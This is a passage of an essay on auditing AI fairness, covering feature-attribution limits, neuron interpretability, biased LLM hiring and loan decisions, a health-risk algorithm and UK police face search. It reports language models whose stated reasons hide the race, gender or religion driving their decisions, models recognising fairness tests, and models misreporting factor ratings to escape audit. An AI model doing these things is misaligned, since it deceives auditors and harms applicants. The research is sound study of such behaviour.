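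Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their result covers methods that, like SHAP, have two properties: the scores add up to the difference between the applicant's result and a baseline such as the average, and the attribution for the sum of two models equals the sum of their separate attributions. For any such method, any attribution and any behaviour close to the applicant, some model has both that attribution and that behaviour. Someone who has only the attribution therefore can't do better than random guessing at whether more savings would help.

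The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't establish how often real lenders use them. Anyone who can query the model can also avoid the problem by changing the savings figure and seeing how the output changes. The people most affected are applicants, who typically receive only the explanation.

Experiments also cast doubt on how much explanations reveal. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on an irrelevant cue, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also pointed to a cue that the model was not using. Datta and colleagues concluded the same year that explanation tools should help people diagnose unfairness but often do not. They added that an explanation can lead people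 to trust a faulty model if it matches what they already believe.

Later work has found that explanations can also depend on the *random seed*, the number that starts the random choices made in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a lender that trains the same kind of credit model 20 times on the same data, changing only the seed. The model uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which usually go together. SHAP can rank income as the most important input about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. The reason that a US lender gives a refused applicant could therefore depend on the seed.

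Caraker and colleagues prove that when two inputs carry much the same information, no ranking can be faithful to each model, cover every input and stay the same from one model to the next. Some good models rely more on the first input and others more on the second, so a single ranking must misdescribe some of them unless it declares a tie. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable attributions in 68 per cent. Averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models brings the share of reversals below 1 per cent, but leaves equally useful inputs tied.

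One paper concludes that SHAP is unreliable for detecting proxy discrimination when inputs are strongly correlated, because changing the random seed could reverse an auditor's verdict. I would qualify this slightly when a model is already in use, because SHAP still computes the correct scores for that model, which is the one the lender used to refuse the applicant. The instability matters more when an auditor wants to draw conclusions about the lender's next model or its methods in general.

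In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard also consider a model that approves both groups at the same rate but judges them differently. In their illustration, a lender approves two loan applicants who differ only in their group, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and counts income more in the other's favour. Approval rates would not reveal this difference, but attributions might. Their proposed test is that explanations should not vary with the protected attribute, such as ethnicity, among people with the same relevant characteristics.

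The result of this test depends on which characteristics count as relevant. In the two-input loan model, high earners in the north get +20 for their postcode and high earners in the south get −20. If only income is relevant, the model fails, because more of one group lives in the south. If postcode is relevant too, the model passes, because people with the same income and postcode always get the same scores. Even with the explanations open, somebody still has to decide whether a lender may take account of where people live.

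Popoola and Sheppard also state that explanations produced after the fact are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. To certify this, an auditor would need to know what explanation an applicant would have received if her ethnicity, and everything it influences, had been different. The auditor can't infer this from records of real applicants without assumptions about causes, such as whether ethnicity affects where people live. Several research teams have also shown that a developer can make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent. Explanations can still help auditors find bias. If a model takes ethnicity as an input and the attribution gives it a large score, an auditor has good reason to investigate. An explanation that shows no sign of bias is much weaker evidence that the model is unbiased.

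### Reading the model's neurons

Anyone who has the weights can also try to work out what the parts of a model do. A neural network's basic parts are its *neurons*, small units that each combine numbers from earlier in the network and pass on a result. For several years most researchers thought it unpromising to study neurons one by one. The usual reason, given by Anthropic (2023), was that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the network's activity into units that were easier to interpret.

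Work from 2026 suggests that neurons are more readable than this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoders at describing a language model's activity with few active parts. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, calling each a pole, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons.

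The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper on a different Qwen model. They used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

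*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what makes a model's neurons fire and what they add to its output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

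### From a readable part to a biased whole

Suppose an auditor is examining a language model that summarises loan applications, and she finds a neuron that fires on names common in one ethnic group. This is not yet evidence of bias, because the model may use the neuron to spell the names or to recognise a language. She has to find out whether it affects the summaries, for instance by switching it off and comparing the results. If the summaries for that group become more favourable, she has found part of the cause. (Researchers can make similar tests by editing the directions inside a model that represent race or gender.)

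If nothing changes, she has learned much less, because a bias can be spread across many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous group's reply to Cammarata, reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each *token*, a word or piece of a word, to keep their predictions almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job. Its result is compatible with that claim, because each neuron could be easy to describe while the combination remained hard to follow.

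For example, a thousand neurons might respond to districts, schools, jobs and turns of phrase, and each might lower an applicant's score by a hundredth of a point. Together they would lower it by ten points, but an auditor who read their descriptions one at a time would see nothing wrong. The 2 to 4 per cent of poles that nobody understands could matter too. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so it would have between 40,000 and 80,000 of these.

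There is some reason to think auditors can handle this. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. We can't assume prejudices work the same way, but if they do, an auditor who traced a prejudice to its neurons could recognise the concepts they represent.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had added. Some of the models had acquired their behaviour through subliminal learning, where a reader can find no hint of the trait in the training data, so open weights can reveal things that open data does not. The method requires the original model as well as the fine-tuned one, which makes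 it less suited to finding a prejudice that the original already had. The paper also tested neurons on detecting harmful text, where they were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Better tools of this kind would make the calculation itself less opaque, which is a good reason to give auditors the weights. They would not supply the facts about applicants missing from the two-input loan model, and in the United States the lender may not have those facts either. Datta and colleagues point out that the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, meant to prevent discrimination, generally stop lenders from collecting demographic information about credit applicants. Mortgages are an exception, and public mortgage data has let outsiders see continuing racial discrimination.

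## Whether a language model's stated reasons reveal its biases

Reading a model's neurons takes open weights, special tools and an expert, but a language model can also give reasons in ordinary English. For example, a model that a lender uses to assess loan applications can write a paragraph about each applicant's income and debts before approving or refusing the loan. Researchers call the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer its *chain of thought*. Some models write one only when the prompt asks for it, while *reasoning models* learn to do so in training.

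A chain of thought is itself an output of the model, and it may omit the factor that tipped the decision. It does have advantages as a form of disclosure, since it concerns one particular applicant, anyone can read it, and the lender could keep a copy for every decision. If the text gave an applicant's ethnicity as a reason for refusing her, a regulator probably wouldn't need statistical analysis to identify the bias.

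### Neutral reasons for unequal decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for such omissions in hiring. They took more than 100 real résumés of IT workers and varied only the name and pronouns, to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate. A model then decided whether to interview each candidate. Since the qualifications were identical across versions, any systematic difference in interview rates had to come from the name or pronouns.

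Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second warned of legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups. The third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth set out principles of fair hiring at length.

The instructions worked with simple prompts like those in earlier studies, where the gaps were about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, which suggests that a test result can depend on how realistic the test is. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.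 Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the gaps were much the same after they deleted it.

Asking models for a sentence or two of reasoning reduced bias only some of the time. When the prompt included Meta's description, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

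Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning behind the biased decisions for keywords and also had GPT-4o read it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which can produce longer reasoning, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never acknowledged either.

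In one pair, Claude accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. Both texts list a long career in military IT, and both remark that the résumé could look more polished. In Williams's case the text calls her core skills transferable, while in Baker's the same military background counts against him. Either text would seem reasonable to someone who saw only one of them, which is all that an applicant would normally see. (A single pair is weak evidence of bias, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt on two occasions. The evidence is the gap across all the résumés.)

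The reasoning may have been so uninformative because the model didn't need it to do the task. To solve a hard problem, a model may have to write down intermediate results, so the text contains part of the work. Karvonen and Marks suggest that screening a résumé is different, because a model can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision.

Removing the names does not eliminate the bias either. In another test, Karvonen and Marks gave the models anonymous résumés that listed membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are White. The college served as a proxy for race, although it could also signal prestige or other things.

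### Correcting the bias inside the model

Karvonen and Marks had the weights of four open models, so they could change the models' calculations directly. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. We can think of an activation as a point in a space with many dimensions. Earlier research had found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in this space. The fix for race works as follows, and the fix for gender uses the same method.

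1. Run the model on texts that signal one race or the other, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary widely do not dominate. Scale the result to a length of one. This is the direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
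4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint along u and leave the rest of it alone:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along the direction. Suppose the two group averages lie at 3 and 1, so the midpoint is 2. An activation at 3.4 moves back by 1.4, and one at 0.5 moves forward by 1.5. Both end up at 2, so later layers cannot use this direction to distinguish them.

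On prompts where the written instructions had failed, the edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1 point. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using short synthetic texts about hiring and other decisions, yet the edit also reduced the gap between colleges. This is good evidence that the models had been treating the college as a sign of race.

The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In one realistic setting, it raised the share of all candidates whom Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5 to 67 per cent, and lowered Mistral Small 24B's share from 39.7 to 32.9 per cent. An employer who closed the gap this way could also change how many people get an interview.

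With access to the model's internals, Karvonen and Marks could correct a bias that the text did not show, but only because they already knew which attributes to look for. They had learned this by comparing decisions. They could not have learned from their method that they should look for a direction for religion, for example. Nor could they apply it to the commercial models, whose weights are secret.

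### Searching for biases that the reasons leave out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such attributes. They call a factor an *unverbalized bias* if changing it flips the model's decisions in one direction more often than the other, beyond what chance would explain, and the model cites the factor in at most 30 per cent of the flipped cases. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but only repeating it from the application does not.

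Arcuschin and colleagues used one language model to read 30 applications and propose factors that might sway a decision. A second model rewrote applications in pairs that differed in one factor, and a third checked the tested model's reasoning. The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs in which both applications received the same decision. If 100 pairs receive different decisions and the factor has no effect, about 50 should favor each version, so a split of 70 to 30 would be very unlikely. The researchers required stronger evidence than usual because they tested many factors at once.

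They applied this to seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. They found 52 unverbalized biases, some of which were versions of the same bias, with an average size of 3.4 points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. Whether any of these differences is wrong is a separate question. The two Gemma models also favoured loan applications written in formal English, a bias that an auditor working from a list of protected groups might never have tested for.

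To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a particular bias and either hide it or state it openly. The method detected 85 per cent of the hidden biases and flagged none of the open ones as hidden. The sizes of the 52 real biases are less certain. For a third of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero, even though the paired test found an effect.

### How often the reasons should mention a factor

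In the loan task, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion shifted Claude Sonnet 4's approvals by 3.7 points in favour of minority religions. The model cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debts as too high for his income in one version and as acceptable in the other, although the figures were the same.

The 12.4 per cent rate is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it appears, because even perfectly faithful reasoning would not have cited religion every time. The models answered with some randomness, so many decisions would have flipped regardless of religion. The published p-value (the probability of such a lopsided result by chance) implies that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Religion need only explain the excess of about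 90, or a quarter of the flips. Reasoning that cited religion whenever it mattered might therefore cite it in only a quarter of the flipped cases, which is still below the 30 per cent threshold.

The same estimate is possible for the other biases that Arcuschin and colleagues describe in detail.

| Factor, model and task | Shift in points | Flips the factor has to explain (estimate) | Flips in which the model cited it |
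|---|---|---|---|
| Religion, Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 25% | 12.4% |
| Gender, Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 25% | 10.9% |
| Good English, Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 | 35% | 1.0% |
| Formal tone, Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 50% | 2.4% |
| Ethnicity, Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 60% | 1.7% |

The religion example is one of the weaker cases, and ethnicity is a much stronger one. In one pair of applications, a janitor with an income of $156,564 asked for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income implausible for a janitor in its reasoning, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong in its reasoning and approved the loan.

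The same kind of omission appears when models recommend people. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) had seven mostly small models choose between invented doctors and give a brief reason. A female name raised a doctor's chance of being chosen by 2.5 percentage points, and Hispanic, South Asian and Black names raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with White names. If the stated reasons were faithful, they would have mentioned gender or ethnicity in perhaps a few of every hundred choices, but they did so in at most three of every ten thousand.

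### What models do mention

Models do disclose many of the factors that influence them. The tables in *Biases in the Blind Spot* list 40 further combinations of model and factor in which the model cited the factor too often for the bias to count as unverbalized. In the loan task, for example, six of the seven models cited religion that often, while Claude rarely cited it. The tables also leave out factors that every model cited, such as how near a job candidate lived. Arcuschin and colleagues describe the cited factors as significant influences, but their method drops many of them before the final test, so some may have had little effect.

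xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven. It brought up one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 did so in 6 per cent. In one case, its reasoning inferred from the name Shanice that the applicant probably belonged to a minority. In admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in her favour because it added diversity. In loan decisions, it typically noted the background and called it irrelevant.

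Such a remark shows that the model noticed the applicant's race, but not that race made no difference. The 30 per cent rule counts dismissing race as citing it, so a model could dismiss race in every case, be influenced by it anyway, and have no unverbalized bias by this definition.

### Whether asking for reasons makes decisions fairer

Results from 2026 give little support for the idea that asking a model for reasons, even incomplete ones, improves its decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on anonymous résumés from Singapore that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, so the direction of bias in the American-style tests above is not universal.

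Tan and colleagues ran each test with and without asking the model for a two- or three-sentence explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose with explanations from 0.065 to 0.072 when models compared two résumés, and from 0.063 to 0.072 when they scored résumés separately. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant trend in either direction. Explanations therefore did not reliably help, but the higher averages are not enough to conclude that they did harm.

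Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, found similarly mixed results in five open models. They used multiple-choice questions designed to elicit gender stereotypes. The right answer was always that the text did not give enough information to decide. On one set of questions, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-8B's share of right answers from 43 to 76 per cent, but Qwen-7B, which scored 98 per cent without it, did slightly worse. Some chains of thought were logically correct but still ended in a stereotyped answer.

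They also trained small classifiers to predict from the models' activations whether an answer would be stereotyped. The classifiers usually succeeded, with or without step-by-step reasoning, so the activations still contained the information behind the bias even when the answers improved.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its decisions in ways that have nothing to do with bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that asking GPT-4 and other models of its period for reasons made them up to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone, but did not consistently reduce gender bias.

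### Whether newer models are different

Most of these experiments used models that are now old, and the biases have since changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 14 models and finds that every one from 2024 or later had either no racial gap in hiring or a gap of at most about 3 points in favour of Black applicants. Gender gaps have persisted in at least some settings. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women in a Japanese hiring test even when the prompt told them to ignore the candidate's name and gender.

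In the most up-to-date of these studies, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) also found no such difference in 1,386 comparisons across 17 models, with reasoning switched on and off. Their results on pain ratings were precise, but those on opioid prescriptions were too imprecise to rule out sizeable gaps.

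These encouraging results count against assuming that every new model hides a bias. The models may, however, have recognised the tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them afterwards what an obvious comparison had been for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. But they volunteered this for only 2 per cent of the disguised comparisons, and the disguised hiring test still showed no penalty of the size an earlier study had reported.

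A more serious limitation is that Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, mostly with reasoning switched off, and accepted only numbers as answers. Karvonen and Marks found their large gaps only after adding details about the employer. Because Vohra and Ravikiran's newer study did not ask models for reasons, it also cannot show whether the latest models' reasons have become more complete.

### What an auditor can do with stated reasons

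Reasons are more informative when an auditor compares them across many cases, and they can expose a bias that the decisions do not. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications, each in two versions with the same applicant finances. One version placed the home in its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and the other placed it in a mostly White neighbourhood with similar incomes. A model that refused the loan had to choose its reasons from the nine standard codes that US lenders report.

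Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often, by as much as 20.6 points. The fourth, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions almost equally often. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the minority neighbourhood, and the difference was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of state and group. Such differences were small. The largest for a Llama model was an average of 2.46 reasons against 2.27. Even so, they could matter to applicants, who use the reasons to decide what to fix before applying again.

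No single refusal would have revealed this pattern. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably remove the pattern, and they widened the gap in how often "Other" was used, which is the vaguest code and the hardest to contest.

An auditor could also ask a model to rate how much each factor influenced its answer, and then check the ratings by changing the factors. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can reward false ratings if the auditor checks only the factors that the model rates as important. Suppose changing the applicant's gender alters the answer half the time, so the true rating is 0.5. An auditor who tries three changes will measure 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even the true rating will look somewhat wrong. A model rewarded for accurate ratings would do best to rate every factor at zero, because the auditor would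 then check none of them and find no errors.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the auditor can remove this incentive by giving every factor some chance of being checked, whatever the model reports. When they explained the rewards to five commercial models, the models switched between true ratings and zeros almost exactly as the theory predicts. This does not mean that models conceal factors in ordinary use, where nobody offers them such rewards, but it is a good reason for an auditor to choose some of her tests without first looking at the model's reasons.

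## Why a disclosed result may not hold where the system is used

The third assumption is that test results hold in use. It can fail because a system behaves differently with real people and in real settings than it did in the test. For example, a lender might test its loan model on salaried applicants and later find that it makes more mistakes about the self-employed. The assumption can also fail when the system behaves exactly as published, if someone uses it for a purpose that makes the same behaviour unjust. If the lender later uses the same scores to decide which late payers to take to court, a bias in the scores will affect who gets sued.

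### An accurate prediction put to an unjust use

The best-known case of the second kind comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The tool calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

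The score accurately predicted what a patient's care would cost. Among the study's roughly 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients, those with the same score went on to have about the same costs, whatever their race. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so they had to be more ill to get the same help.

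The tool could predict cost accurately but still mislead about illness because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of doctors, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. They also estimated that if the hospital replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill, the Black share of the automatic places would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

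The same scores would suit a finance office setting next year's budget. It needs to predict what the hospital will actually spend, including the effects of unequal access, so a forecast of what patients ought to receive would give it the wrong total. Even budgeting can become unjust, though. If an insurer paid each clinic according to predicted costs, a clinic with many Black patients would get less money for equally sick people. The scores are less suited to choosing patients for extra care, because the hospital wants to find the people who need help most, and past spending understates the needs of anyone who had trouble getting treatment.

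An evaluator who read the model's specification would have learned that race was not an input, that the target was cost, and that the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. She might have questioned the choice of target, but to show that anyone was disadvantaged she would have needed information that was not about the model. She had to know that hospitals used the score to allocate care, and she needed each patient's race and a measure of health that did not depend on spending. Obermeyer and colleagues took their measure of health from the hospital's medical records, which contained diagnoses and test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

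The remedy was fairly simple. In models the researchers trained themselves, changing the target from cost to the number of chronic conditions raised the Black share of the top 3 per cent from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data, and a version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced that bias by 84 per cent.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that computer scientists go wrong when they treat fairness as a property of software, separate from the people and institutions around it. One such error is the *portability trap*, which is reusing a tool designed for one social setting in another where it misleads or does harm. Using a finance office's cost forecast in a clinic would be an example.

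Attempts to remove bias can go wrong in the same way. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, consider a language model trained not to produce racially discriminatory language. This training improves a chatbot, but it may make the model useless for finding clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home.

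### A police search tool with a different bias at each setting

A single setting can greatly change a system's behaviour, as it does in the face search software used by British police. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, for instance from a doorbell camera. The software gives each custody photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches above a *match threshold*.

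On 4 December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report on a test of this software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, which included equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches the database also contained another picture of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In 3,914 searches it contained no other picture of the volunteer, so any photograph that scored above the threshold was a false match.

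With no threshold, the software ranked the right picture first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. But with this setting it also returns someone else's picture whenever the person is not in the database. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also some true ones.

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right person found, all groups** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
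| **False match, all groups** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |

Depending on the threshold, someone could truthfully report that the software produces about five times as many false matches for Black women as for White women (at 0.7), almost 100 times as many (at 0.8) or no more (at 0.9). The ratio at 0.8 is very uncertain, because the laboratory ran only about 800 searches for White women, so a rate of 0.1 per cent amounts to roughly one false match. The gap of nearly 10 percentage points at that threshold is more certain. The differences between White and other volunteers, and between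 Black women and Black men, were both statistically significant. Age also mattered, with false matches in 5.2 per cent of searches for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

The bias is different at the strictest threshold, 0.9. The software made no false matches, but it found only 83 per cent of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 99 per cent of the Asian men. Whether that hurts Black men depends on why the police are searching. A miss helps a guilty suspect, but not his victim. The Home Office notes that police also use the tool to identify missing and dead people, and a missing man's family gains nothing when the software fails to match him.

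When the person in a submitted picture is not in the database, false matches mainly threaten people whose custody photographs resemble the picture, and who may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. Which groups this affects most depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. At a threshold of 0.7, if police searched equally often for each of the six groups, 37 per cent of the top-ranked false matches would be Black women and 4 per cent White men. When the laboratory weighted the searches to resemble police arrests, the shares became 9 and 29 per cent. Black women are still badly over-represented, because they account for only about 1 per cent of those arrests, while White men account for 69 per cent.

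### Who chose the threshold

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, draw on internal documents to report that police chiefs changed the threshold for a potential match twice in about a month. The chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

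The drop from 56 to 14 per cent does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated every false match and lowered the rate of true matches by only 7 percentage points, so many of the lost leads may have pointed to the wrong people. But the volunteers' pictures were good. Blurred pictures from street cameras tend to match even the right custody photograph less closely, so a high threshold may discard more true matches in real investigations. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe do not settle how many of the lost leads were correct, which anyone judging the chiefs' decision would want to know.

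The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office's summary puts the software's success rate at the police setting at over 99 per cent. If this figure comes from the laboratory's test with a threshold applied, the threshold must be about 0.8 or lower. At those settings, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else. The Home Office describes the problem more mildly in its summary, as errors affecting some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

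The public also learned of this late. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones dates the laboratory's first findings to March 2024 and the final version to April 2025, eight months before publication. The data protection regulator, the ICO, met regularly with the Home Office and police but heard of the bias only in the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

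### What the laboratory test left out

Even a reader who knew the threshold could not work out how often the software wrongly makes someone a suspect. The real database has a different mix of people and is about 100 times larger than the one in the test. Its size means more people might happen to resemble the suspect, so false matches at any given threshold are probably more common. The laboratory also tested only the software, not the trained operator and the investigating officer who are supposed to check every match.

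Leaving out the officers is an example of what Selbst and colleagues call the *framing trap*, the failure to consider the whole system in which fairness matters. The omission was reasonable for a laboratory that wanted to measure an algorithm. But the Home Office relies on those officers as its main safeguard against the bias, and the test did not examine the most important question about that safeguard, which is whether it works. The officers' job is hard because the software selects the faces that look most like the suspect's.

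In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on how officers use facial recognition matches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, describes investigators who did not know that a match is only a lead and that they needed other evidence before acting on it. Some checked too little, and in a few cases officers relied on matches so heavily that they acted inappropriately. The inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposes people who should not have been in the database to false matches.

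The investigators' behaviour fits another error listed by Selbst and colleagues, the *ripple effect trap*, which is overlooking how a new tool changes the way people around it work. A detective who would hesitate to arrest someone on the strength of a resemblance spotted by a colleague may be more willing to do so when the match comes from a computer.

The extent of the harm is still unclear. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to documents Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake. The APCC, the association of elected commissioners who oversee police forces, agreed that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case and called this "more by luck than design".

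A test result also applies only to the version tested. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's facial recognition software when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). If so, anyone who judged the police system by the manufacturer's latest results would have underestimated its bias.

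The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that this algorithm is accurate at settings where the laboratory found no significant difference between groups. The police still have to choose one of those settings and keep to it. A finding of no significant difference also doesn't rule out a real gap, because a small test can miss one. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software's differences in false matches were not significant either, even though the rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for White women. The Home Office plans to monitor the new service in use, which should provide better evidence than another laboratory test. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

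### When a model suspects a test

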